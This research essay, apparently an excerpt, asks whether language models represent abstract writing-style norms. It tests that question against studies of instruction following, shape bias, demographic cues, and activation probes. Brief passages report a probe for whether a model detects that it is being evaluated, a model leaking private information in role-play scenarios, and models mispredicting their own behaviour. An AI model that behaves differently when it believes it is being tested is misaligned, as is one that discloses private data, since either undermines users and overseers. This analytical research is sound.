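Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set up the most direct conflict between an instruction and a pattern of earlier responses. A user tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation. The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 completed turns in which the assistant does something else, ask a new question, and record whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern.

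In five versions of the test, the answer is a fixed phrase. For example, the user may ask for "USA" in reply to everything, while all the inserted answers are "EU". Eight other versions need a full response. They set Russian against French, JavaScript against Python, liking to be helpful against disliking it, and a casual, emoji-filled persona against a formal academic one. For the last pair, which is about style, a language model judged each answer. The researchers left unclear answers out of the score but reported how many there were, so their score works like setting bias, and the share of unclear answers is 100% minus coverage.

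The table gives the average share of answers that followed the instruction. The last column is the smallest number of inserted turns, among the twelve numbers tested, at which that share was 50% or lower for full responses.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full responses | Turns needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
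| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 32% | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 22% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 4% | 1 |

The averages range from 1% to 99% for fixed phrases, but only from 4% to 70% for full responses, which are more like stories. The averages also depend on which conversation lengths were tested. Half of the twelve lengths had eight inserted turns or fewer, and including more long conversations would have lowered the averages.

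GPT-5.2 stayed above 50% for longer than any other model, but its average was only 57%, so it can't have been far above 50% for most of that range. One reason may be that it treated the tasks differently, following the instruction to express liking for helpfulness 48 percentage points more often than the instruction to express dislike. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, followed every instruction after a single contrary turn, but its rate then declined. The full-response figures pool all eight versions, so none of them measures how a model handles style alone.

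Both cues here are stronger than those in the rabbit request. The instruction tells the model directly what to do, whereas a bedtime setting leaves it to infer the style. The contrary pattern looks like the model's own established way of answering, which makes it a stronger cue than unusual phrasing in a request. The percentages therefore can't predict how these models would write the rabbit story. The finding that carries over is that the same model, given the same instruction, can follow either cue, depending on how much contrary text comes between the instruction and its answer. The experiment can't show whether the number of contrary examples or the distance from the instruction matters more, since each extra turn increases both.

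Models can be wrong about which cue they will follow, so asking them can't replace the test. When Camassa and Shiller had models predict their next answer in the fixed-phrase versions, Llama 3.3 70B predicted in 14% of cases that it would follow the instruction, but it followed the instruction in 93%.

A different conflict arises when a developer tells a model that its users are young children, and a user then asks how to remortgage a house. An answer written for a child would follow the developer's description. But the question is evidence that the description is wrong, at least for this user, so an answer written for an adult could reflect a better guess about the audience rather than a failure to follow the description. The rabbit request avoids some of this ambiguity because the user isn't the audience.

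### Why the results differ

Models do much better when the prompt states explicitly what the user wants. When Oh and colleagues added an instruction that named the language of the answer, all five models got nearly every answer right. The models could therefore write in both languages, but without the instruction they had failed to work out which one the user expected. In a sample of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, users specified a language in only 45.

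The researchers also tried a general rule that explained the norm without naming the answer, telling the models to respond in the language that supplies the grammar. They then added four worked examples. The table shows how often each model answered in English when the question had English grammar and Korean phrases.

| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 97% | 99% |
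| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 41% | 17% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 26% | 3% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52% | 46% | 48% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro applied the rule reliably, and Qwen 2.5 did much worse with the rule than without it. A style instruction such as "use short words" resembles naming the language, and Jalal-Kamali's check of explicit style requests found that models follow them well. A statement such as "match your style to the audience" is closer to the general rule, and these results give little reason to assume that every model would apply it.

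Reasoning before the answer also helps more when the prompt contains an explicit instruction. In Camassa and Shiller's full-response tests, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% and Hermes 4 from 4% to 60%. When Oh and colleagues asked models to choose a language before answering, most did worse on the simpler prompts. The answer matched the language chosen in the reasoning more than 92% of the time, so most errors came from choosing the wrong language. Reasoning can help a model follow an instruction it would otherwise forget, but it doesn't help a model that can't tell what the user expects.

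Sometimes reasoning even leads the model away from the instruction. In one test, the user had asked Hermes 4 for Russian translations, and the inserted turns were in French. The model went back and forth in its reasoning, decided that the user had probably meant French, and gave a French translation. In another test, it concluded that the answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". Only the French translation involved a judgement about what the user wanted, but a score based on outputs would count both as following the pattern.

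The effect of training depends on what the training rewards. This can be seen in OLMo 3.1, whose developers released versions from several stages. After training on example answers alone, the model followed the instruction in 30% of full-response tests with one contrary turn. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), it did so in 94%. Additional reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made no difference.

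Yet preference training didn't help models choose the right language. In the OLMo and Qwen families, preference-trained versions leaned more towards Korean than the base models did, including when users expected English. When Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 further pairs that favoured the expected language, its score on English questions with Korean phrases rose from 57% to 66%. Its score on English questions with Chinese phrases, which weren't in the training data, rose from 32% to 49%. But its score on English instructions about Korean texts, a different kind of conflict from the one in its training examples, fell from 48% to 44%.

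The kind of output also affects which cue models follow. Most models in Camassa and Shiller's study followed instructions more often when giving full responses than when giving fixed phrases, and the researchers ran two extra tests on Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B to find out why. One required the model to read each question and classify it in a single word, and the results resembled those for fixed phrases. The other let the model ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography, and the model resisted the contrary pattern at least as well as in the full-response tests. Varying the text therefore seems to help models follow the instruction more than engaging with the question does. One explanation they suggest is that a repeated word is easy for a model to copy exactly, while varied answers share only a general task.

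What Claude Opus 4.6 was told to express also had less influence on whether it complied when it wrote full responses. It followed instructions to give friendly or true fixed phrases 87% of the time and hostile or false ones 6% of the time. When it had to express a liking or dislike for being helpful within a longer answer, the gap was one percentage point. For GPT-5.2, the gap was larger in longer answers (48 points) than for fixed phrases (22 points). Experiments with one-word answers probably exaggerate how readily a model would follow a contrary pattern when writing a bedtime story, because a story is varied text. But they don't show how much the scholarly phrasing of a single request would affect the story, because none of the inserted patterns was part of the request itself.

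## If the setting wins, does the model represent a norm?

Imagine a model that writes a simple story in response to the rabbit request and keeps doing so as researchers make the phrasing more scholarly. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents a norm about how to write for children. The argument has four steps:

1. When setting and wording conflict, the output has the register that the setting calls for.
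2. So the wording did not determine the register.
3. So information about the setting determined it.
4. Information that connects a setting with a suitable register is an abstract norm representation.

If the model writes a simple story, the scholarly phrasing didn't determine its register, but the setting may not have either. The model may write simply by default, or favor one register for an unrelated reason, like the models that answered English questions in Korean. It may also respond only to the words "bedtime" and "children" in the setting sentence.

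The final step is less well supported. If the setting sentence changed the output, the model has met at most one of the three conditions for an abstract norm representation. Testing one description of one familiar setting provides no evidence that the model's information would hold across other wordings or extend to new settings.

### Vision networks that followed shape but missed its arrangement

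Vision researchers have already checked a conclusion of this kind. Training on Stylized-ImageNet gave a network a high shape bias, which suggested that it recognised objects as people do, by how their parts fit together. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested networks on animal silhouettes, flipping the top half of each from left to right and rejoining it to the bottom half. Elder calls these images "Frankensteins" in an article from York University and says "they have all the right local features, but in the wrong places".

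People were worse at recognising the Frankensteins than the original silhouettes, but the networks did equally well on both. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), a review of this research, notes that a ResNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet also did equally well on both, so its training had not made it sensitive to the arrangement of the shape's parts. The review adds that silhouettes involve a domain shift, so the networks might still use the arrangement of parts when recognising photographs.

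*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result without silhouettes. Each trial had one photograph and two synthetic pictures that rearranged the photograph's local patterns. The researchers compared a network's internal vectors for the three pictures and counted the most different one as its choice of odd one out. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the photograph in 69.4% of trials, the one trained on stylised pictures in 52.6%, and people in 85.5%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

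Wen and colleagues argue that the conflict test treats texture and global shape as the only cues a network could use. But a network that doesn't rely on texture could use small details of shape, such as an owl's eye. Their own test isn't a pure measure of arrangement either, because the other two pictures look artificial and a network could use that difference to pick out the photograph.

Some newer networks are sensitive to how the parts of an image are arranged. Doshi and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scored a point only if it named both animals. Two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%) scored 24% and 78% on these pairs. Shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in scores across models, so it was a poor guide to whether a network was sensitive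 to arrangement.

The setting sentence could work the same way as the silhouettes. A model could respond to pieces of a setting, like "five-year-old" and "bedtime", without using the relations between them, such as who will hear the text and who merely asked for it.

### Losing a conflict does not show absence

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model has no information about a cue it didn't follow. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave conflict images to two networks that preferred texture, then trained simple classifiers to read the shape category from the networks' hidden layers. There were 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

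| Network | Images for which the network itself named the shape | Shape read from a hidden layer | Texture read from the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet's hidden layers contained more accessible information about shape than about texture, although its answers usually followed texture. The shape information decreased in the final layers, which suggests that the network discarded some of it before producing an answer. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) also criticizes tests that use only a network's final classification.

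A model that writes a scholarly rabbit story could likewise have information that a simple one would be more suitable. An easy check is to show the model both stories and ask which is better for the child. If it chooses the simple one, it has some relevant information that didn't control its writing. Under the definition used here, that information represents a norm only if it affects the model's writing on at least some other prompts.

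### How much a setting win is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a single result should change someone's confidence. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the model has an abstract norm representation and $R$ a rival, such as a detector for the word "bedtime". For simplicity, assume that one of the two is true. Let $W$ be a setting win, meaning a simple story in response to the rabbit request. Then

$$P(N \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(W \mid N)\,P(N) + P(W \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

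The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone gives $N$ a probability of 0.30 before the test, and expects a setting win with probability 0.9 if $N$ is true and 0.8 if $R$ is true. After a win, the probability of $N$ is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.30}{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 0.33$$

The result hardly helps decide between the two hypotheses because both predicted it. Further wins on similar prompts may help even less. The 0.8 could mean that 80% of such detectors would be strong enough to win every time. After one win, the model's detector is presumably one of the strong ones, so the rival hypothesis predicts the next win with near certainty.

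With the same numbers, a loss would lower the probability of $N$ from 0.30 to about 0.18. That is a larger change than a win produces, but it assumes that a model with a norm representation loses only 10% of the time. This may be too optimistic, given the networks that encoded shape but answered with texture. If the chances of a win were 0.6 under $N$ and 0.5 under $R$, a loss would lower the probability only to 0.26.

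Researchers learn more from one new prompt for which the hypotheses give different predictions than from many repetitions of the same prompt. Suppose a new prompt implies a young listener without any of the usual words, and a simple story has a probability of 0.8 under $N$ and 0.2 under $R$. If the probability of $N$ is 0.33 after the first win, a simple story would raise it to about 0.66 and a scholarly one would lower it to about 0.11.

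### Implying the setting without genre words

The most obvious rival is a lexical cue detector that responds to "bedtime", "story" or "children". To test it, researchers can replace the setting sentence with a description that avoids these words:

> The text is for Ana to read aloud to her brother, who can nearly tie his shoes and needs to be asleep by half past seven.

A reader can work out that the brother is about five and that the text should be easy and calming. If the model still writes a simple story when the events are described in scholarly wording, it wasn't relying on the genre words. But it could be relying on a longer list of words that includes "shoes" and "asleep".

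Two prompts with exactly the same words can rule out any detector that only checks which words are present:

> The text is for a five-year-old, and a biologist asked for it.

> The text is for a biologist, and a five-year-old asked for it.

These prompt pairs are the written equivalent of the Frankenstein silhouettes, since both prompts contain the same pieces in a different arrangement. A suitable text would be simple for one prompt and scholarly for the other. A model that only detects the phrase "for a five-year-old" would still pass, so the test needs several pairs with different grammar. Another pair could be "A five-year-old will listen to the text while a biologist waits" and "A biologist will listen to the text while a five-year-old waits."

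### Do different cues to one setting have the same effect?

If a model represents a setting in a way that doesn't depend on wording, different cues for that setting should change its output in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested a similar assumption about users. Researchers often give a model one sign of a user's race or gender, such as a first name, and assume the effect shows how the model responds to that group in general.

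The study compared four kinds of cue: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered thousands of requests for advice about health, salaries and the law with a yes, a no or a number.

For each request $i$ and cue $c$, the researchers calculated how much the cue changed the average answer:

$$d_c(i) = y_c(i) - y_0(i)$$

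Here $y_c(i)$ is the average answer with the cue and $y_0(i)$ is the average without one. The study then correlated these changes across requests. If two cues to the same group were interchangeable, the correlation would be close to 1.

The changes in answers correlated at about 0.99 between different lists of names, but only about 0.66 on average between different kinds of cue. Dialect was the least like the others, with an average correlation of 0.49. The same kind of cue for two different racial groups produced changes that correlated at about 0.98, so the form of the cue affected the answers more than the group it was supposed to indicate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

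Tonneau and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, the models often missed the cue. When asked to name the user's race, Llama 3.1 identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit statement, 14.8% from dialect, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Second, the cues changed the prompt's reading difficulty. Earlier conversations raised its Flesch–Kincaid grade by 4.5 to 5.1, and the grade independently affected the answers.

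A style test could copy this design by conveying the bedtime setting in four ways:

| Kind of cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | The text is a bedtime story for five-year-old children. |
| Description of the listener | Ana will read it to her brother, who can nearly tie his shoes. |
| Physical use | Each line will go under a picture of the rabbit, on pages thick enough for small hands. |
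| Earlier conversation | The user has been asking which night light suits a daughter who has just started school. |

Researchers would combine each cue with many descriptions of events, measure how much the register changes from the no-cue prompt, and correlate the changes. They would need to match the cues for reading difficulty, or they could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of setting. They should also ask the model who the audience is. If it can't identify the audience as a small child, a scholarly output shows a failure to recognise the setting rather than the lack of a norm.

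Near-identical answers for two racial groups can be desirable, because advice about unexplained weight loss, for example, shouldn't depend on race. In a test of style norms, the groups are settings, and a bedtime story should read differently from a journal article. High correlations between cues to the same setting would therefore be encouraging only if cues to different settings produced clearly different registers. Even then, the model could be using a separate detector for each kind of cue.

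### Memorised pairings and rare settings

A model that responds to more than individual words may still have only memorised a link between one genre and one style. Bedtime stories are common in training text, and most are written in a simple style. A model could learn that pairing and recognise the genre from many descriptions without learning why a simple style suits bedtime stories.

Rare settings make this explanation less likely, especially when the genre and the audience call for different registers. Consider a contract between two six-year-olds about sharing a bicycle, which both of them have to understand. A model that follows the usual link between contracts and legal prose would write "the parties hereby agree", while one that uses the information about the readers would write "Sam has the bike on Monday. Mia has it on Tuesday." Some people would want mock-legal language as a joke,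 so the prompt should say that the children will read the contract without help.

Nobody can be sure that a setting is absent from a model's training text, but researchers can at least search open collections for close matches. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, searched eight major collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Such a search can't find a similar setting described in other words. Researchers therefore need to test a range of rare settings, since one surprising success could come from an example that the search missed.

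### Mentioning a setting without requesting its genre

The phrase "bedtime story" may also work as an instruction. A user who asks for one has in effect asked for the usual features of the genre, so the model could write simply because it is doing what it was told. To test this, the prompt can mention the listener without requesting any genre:

> Tell me what happened to the rabbit. My daughter is listening too, and she turns five tomorrow.

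The scholarly description of the events would follow. This prompt doesn't name a kind of text with a known style, so if the model answered in simple language, the information about the listener would have to be the reason.

A different prompt mentions the genre when it is irrelevant:

> I've just finished reading my daughter a bedtime story. Now I need a text about these events for my colleagues, who study wild rabbits.

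Here a simple story would suggest that the model was responding to the mere presence of "bedtime story".

Zimmerman and colleagues used a similar contrast between mentioning something and asking for it. They gave models three prompts. One included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English but asked for a story in ordinary English. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The third had no list. The table shows the rare pairs' median share of all letter pairs in the stories, based on 50 stories for each model and prompt.

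| Model | No list | List, but ordinary English requested | List as a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The same list had a slight effect when the prompt only mentioned it and a very large one when the prompt asked the model to use it, so these models didn't just repeat whatever was in the prompt. But Llama, the one model without instruction tuning, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts with lists. The requests were also more explicit than a description of a child at bedtime, so the results don't show how well a model would tell a relevant setting from an irrelevant one when it has to infer the style.

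### Moving and reweighting the cues

A setting may also win because of its position in the prompt or its length. Varying the order and length of the cues tests this. For example, if a model uses simple language only when the setting comes last, a bias toward recent text would explain the result.

Equal length doesn't guarantee equal strength, and in vision a mismatch in strength may have affected a result. The finding by Burgert and colleagues that CNNs rely more on shape than on texture came from two changes that weren't equally severe. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, therefore measured how much harder a change made it to separate the categories, using fixed image features that didn't come from the networks under test. If $J$ is the ratio of the differences between categories to the differences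 within them, the damage is

$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

When Jiang and colleagues compared blurred pictures with distorted ones at similar levels of damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur, which mainly removes texture. This reversed the earlier conclusion. But they also distorted shape by bending the picture instead of shuffling its squares, so matching the levels of damage may not account for the whole reversal.

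For the rabbit prompts, researchers could make each cue gradually vaguer and compare versions that let raters guess the intended register equally well. If the setting wins throughout this range, its influence doesn't depend on being the more obvious cue. The model could still be relying on a memorised pairing of setting and register.

### One norm or many separate rules?

A model could pass all of these tests with many unrelated rules. One might connect bedtime stories with short sentences, another might connect contracts with legal prose, and a third might handle children's safety notices. Each rule could work for many paraphrases, and together they would produce suitable writing in a wide range of settings without sharing any information about what young readers need.

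Researchers can look for a shared representation behind a model's pairings of setting and style by changing one pairing and seeing whether others change too. For example, they could fine-tune a model to write bedtime stories entirely in questions, then ask it for museum labels and safety notices, some for children and some for adults. If the model has one shared representation of writing for young children, the new style should spread more to the children's texts than to the adults' texts. If it has separate rules for each kind of text, the style should stay mostly within bedtime stories. The adults' texts are essential controls because fine-tuning could make the model write in questions everywhere.

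Transfer tests have shown that vision networks can learn a task narrowly. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to report whether a polygon with a dot inside had more sides than a polygon without one. The networks learned the task on polygons with three to five sides but did no better than guessing on polygons with six to ten. People learned the relation from relatively few examples and applied it fully to the new shapes.

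Partial transfer is also hard to interpret. In another task, the networks were trained to report whether a dot was inside a closed outline. They reached 74% accuracy after training and about 66% with two new kinds of outline, where guessing would give 50%. Follow-up experiments indicated that the networks weren't using enclosure to answer, although they seemed to have learned something about it. A language model could similarly extend a children's style to a new setting only because the prompts share a word or a sentence pattern. These were older networks for classifying images, so their failures don't show how language models would perform.

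### A town where children's stories sound like contracts

Researchers can also invent a norm that contradicts the real one. Suppose that in the fictional town of Veldmoor, people tell children's stories in legal prose. Everything else in Veldmoor is written as it would be elsewhere. A suitable rabbit story for a Veldmoor child might begin:

> The Rabbit ("the Little One") shall search beneath one (1) tree. Should the search fail, the Little One may look behind one (1) log. Upon the return of the Mother, both parties shall touch noses, and sleep shall take effect forthwith.

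The request should be worded plainly, so that its wording and the familiar norm both favour a simple story and only the town's norm favours a legal one.

In the easiest version of the test, the prompt states the norm, such as that stories are written in legal prose, and then asks for a story. Success would show that the model can override a familiar pairing of genre and style, but stating the norm amounts to telling the model to write in legal prose. For this reason, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) avoided explicit statements of norms in *Reading the Room*.

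In a harder version, the prompt contains a dozen texts from Veldmoor and never mentions a norm. The texts include children's stories in legal prose, as well as letters, recipes and news in ordinary prose. The model then receives several requests, each in a new conversation.

| Request | If the model inferred the norm | If it copies the most striking examples | If the familiar norm wins |
|---|---|---|---|
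| Story for a Veldmoor five-year-old | Legal | Legal | Simple |
| Puppet play for a Veldmoor nursery | Legal | Legal | Simple |
| Letter to a Veldmoor shopkeeper | Ordinary | Legal | Ordinary |
| Story for a five-year-old in another town | Simple | Legal | Simple |

The puppet play tests whether the model applies the norm to a kind of story that wasn't in the examples. The letter and the other town test whether it has learned where the norm stops applying.

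These texts could also reflect a regularity rather than a norm. Perhaps the storytellers of Veldmoor are retired lawyers. To show that people treat the style as a standard, the examples could include reactions. When a visitor tells a story in simple language, the parents interrupt and ask for it to be told properly. When a storyteller leaves out the lamp that appears in most of the other stories, nobody minds. These reactions would show that the legal prose is a norm and the lamp only a habit, even if both are equally common.

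Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can make this distinction. They added a newcomer, a small Gemma 3 model, to a discussion of difficult exam questions between two GPT-5-nano models. The GPT-5-nano models shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

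A record of the last ten discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. Adding a step in which a model edited each message to fit the community's norms improved the results, but the results varied a lot between models and kinds of norm.

The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The models copied these habits too, and those that followed the real norm best generally copied the most. In one case the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the model's description of the norm also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

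Penalties didn't make the models more selective. When messages were limited to 200 words and the habits included writing a sonnet before answering, most of the models followed the real norm less often and got more questions wrong. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate well but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces.

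This evidence concerns rules that applied to every message, so the models never had to work out which style suits which setting, as the Veldmoor test requires. The Veldmoor test also reverses a real norm instead of inventing an unrelated one. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) used such reversals, for example turning "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" into respect for children. A reversal tests whether a model can overcome a familiar pairing. Failure on an arbitrary norm like "brimble" is easier to interpret as a failure to learn, because there is no such pairing to overcome.

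If a model passed the full Veldmoor test, it would have inferred a connection between a register and a kind of setting, applied it to a new case and limited it correctly. A memorised link between bedtime stories and simple prose couldn't produce that result. But the model would have built the connection from the examples in its prompt, so it might still rely on a memorised link when it writes ordinary bedtime stories.

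The result could also be instruction following, since a set of examples followed by a request can mean "write it the way these people would". Zimmerman and colleagues don't see instruction following and abstraction as competing explanations, because a model can't follow a sufficiently new instruction without some representation of its content. This is a good answer to the claim that the model is only repeating common word sequences, but it doesn't settle whether the model has information about style norms before anyone supplies it in a prompt.

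### What if a detector passes every test?

The objection to this testing is that there may be no difference between a detector and a norm representation. Suppose researchers keep finding that the detector is more general than they thought. It responds to a young listener however the prompt describes one, doesn't respond to children who are only mentioned, works for bicycle contracts and puppet plays, and changes the style of the output. There would then seem to be no reason to call it "just a detector" rather than a norm representation.

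The objection is largely right. The definition of an abstract norm representation mentions only what the information covers and what it does. It doesn't require consciousness, approval of the norm or an ability to explain it. A single mechanism learned from statistics about words would satisfy the definition if it responded to the relation between setting and register in every wording, extended to new settings and controlled the output. Zimmerman and colleagues make the related point that if a pattern can be as abstract as one likes, almost everything a model does counts as matching patterns, so what matters is which patterns it uses.

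But we cannot test a model on every possible prompt. A detector that passes twenty prompts may fail the next one, as the networks did when the polygons gained a sixth side. The more varied the prompts, the harder it is to describe a narrow detector that would pass them all, so confidence that the model represents a norm should rise gradually rather than jump at a particular number of passes.

Many separate detectors could pass the same tests as one general mechanism. But damage to a shared mechanism would affect stories, labels and safety notices together, while damage to one separate detector would affect only its own settings. Prompts and fine-tuning can provide indirect evidence of which arrangement a model uses, and tests on its internal activations can provide more direct evidence.

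Finally, a mechanism can be very general and still represent only what is usual. Suppose most leaflets for hospital patients are in dense medical prose, while doctors and patients agree that they should be in plain language. A model that represents only what is usual would write a dense leaflet, and one that represents the norm would write a plain one. Bedtime stories can't distinguish the two models, because people usually write such stories the way they think they should.

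## What can a model's internal activations add?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can record the activations that the rabbit request produces, train probes on them, and alter them to see how the story changes. This could help distinguish one shared mechanism from many separate detectors. But activations carry many kinds of information at once, and researchers can easily mistake one kind for another.

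### Three things a probe might find

A probe that separates requests for bedtime stories from requests for journal articles could be detecting the register of the prompt's wording, the setting, or the register in which the model is about to write, because these usually agree. The table shows prompts in which they differ.

| Prompt | Wording | Setting | Register of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a bedtime story | Plain | Small child | Simple |
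| Rabbit request, answered simply | Scholarly | Small child | Simple |
| Rabbit request, answered in scholarly prose | Scholarly | Small child | Scholarly |
| Plain request for a bedtime story written like a contract | Plain | Small child | Legal |

When a model follows the setting in a cue-conflict prompt, its output register matches the setting but not the wording. Separating the setting from the output register requires prompts like those in the last two rows.

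A response's register might be detectable in a model's activations before the model starts writing. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from the end of the prompt to predict several properties of the coming response, including its length and which of four animals would appear in a story. The predictions still beat a simple baseline on story prompts from a different collection. Dong and colleagues did not test register, and some of their predictions may reflect the prompt more than a plan, because some questions need longer answers.

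A style norm connects the setting with the register of the output, so it isn't a fourth item of the same kind. In a very simple model, the connection could be

$$r = M s$$

where $s$ is a vector for the setting, $r$ is a vector for the planned register, and $M$ is a matrix of weights. The vectors $s$ and $r$ change from prompt to prompt, but $M$ stays the same. A probe learns from differences between prompts, so it could learn to read $s$ or $r$ but not $M$. The model could therefore apply a norm in every setting without having any activation that a probe could identify as the norm. The prompts about Veldmoor are a possible exception, because there the norm depends on the prompt. Otherwise, the way to find $M$ is to change $s$ and see whether $r$ changes too.

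The closest study of norms inside a model is about privacy. Whether sharing something is appropriate depends on the kind of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it was shared. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, varied one of these factors at a time, with five possible values each. A classifier could identify a factor's value almost perfectly from a small set of activation directions for that factor. With the directions for a different factor, its accuracy was 20%, no better than guessing. These directions correspond to parts of the setting. The prompts came from templates, so the classifier could have succeeded just by recognising a word, such as the one for the recipient.

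Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether sharing was appropriate, and trained probes to read the judgement. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen appropriate case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inappropriate one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on their own examples reached 0.84 on a separate benchmark. The single strongest direction in the activations scored only 0.43, and three directions together reached 0.77. But Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. A model's judgement may be readable when someone asks for it but have little influence on what the model does otherwise.

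### When an accurate probe measures the wrong thing

A probe trained on prompts in which two cues agree can learn the wrong one. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed this with a probe meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is helping a real user. Devbunova trained it on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for exam-style test questions and casual questions from users. It recognised 98.8% of the test questions, but it had learned to detect their format. When Devbunova used another model to rewrite users' questions in an exam format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests, and it missed every test question written as conversation.

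Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced the error on the rewritten questions to 7.2%. This doesn't prove that the new probe detects a question's purpose, because the conversational test items all came from one dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognise. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes the same problem in probes for types of reasoning. The rabbit prompts largely avoid this problem because every setting appears with the same descriptions of events.

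Even a probe that labels every conflict correctly may be partly reading the wording. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument that also applies to style. Let $S$ be 1 for a bedtime story and 0 for a journal article, and let $W$ be 1 for plain wording and 0 for scholarly wording. Suppose a probe gives each prompt the score

$$\text{score} = S + 0.5\,W$$

The two kinds of story prompt score 1.5 and 1, and the two kinds of article prompt score 0.5 and 0. A threshold of 0.75 separates the story prompts from the article prompts, although changing the wording moves the score half as far as changing the setting. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the score moves when only the wording changes.

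Klein trained probes to detect opinions about the service in restaurant reviews. In the training reviews, these opinions matched opinions about the food 90% of the time. Several probes for the model Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. Yet rewriting only the comments about food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between the scores for good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training reviews, the shift was only 2% to 28% for the most accurate probes.

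It also helps to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a query requires. On queries with misleading words, the accuracy of the probes for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%, while that of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83% to 39%. The probes were less reliable than they had seemed, but they still captured some information that was missing from the word counts.

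### Shared features for slang in three languages

Kialy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how a model represents register. Their dataset has 8,621 uses of words that have both a literal and a slang sense, covering 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. The Russian word for "gun", for example, can also mean roughly "banger". They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT at each of these words and used sparse autoencoders to split them into 131,072 features. Each feature $i$ then received a score:

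$$\Delta_i = P(\text{feature } i \text{ active} \mid \text{slang}) - P(\text{feature } i \text{ active} \mid \text{literal})$$

One feature in layer 20 was active for 60% of the slang uses in English and 8% of the literal ones. The figures were 24% and 3% in Hebrew, and 29% and 1% in Russian.

The researchers listed the 100 highest-scoring features for each language and counted how many were on all three lists. There were 9 at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. To find out how many would overlap by chance, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the count each time. The average overlap was 0.74, and it never exceeded 7. Most of the features, about 210 at each layer, were still on only one language's list.

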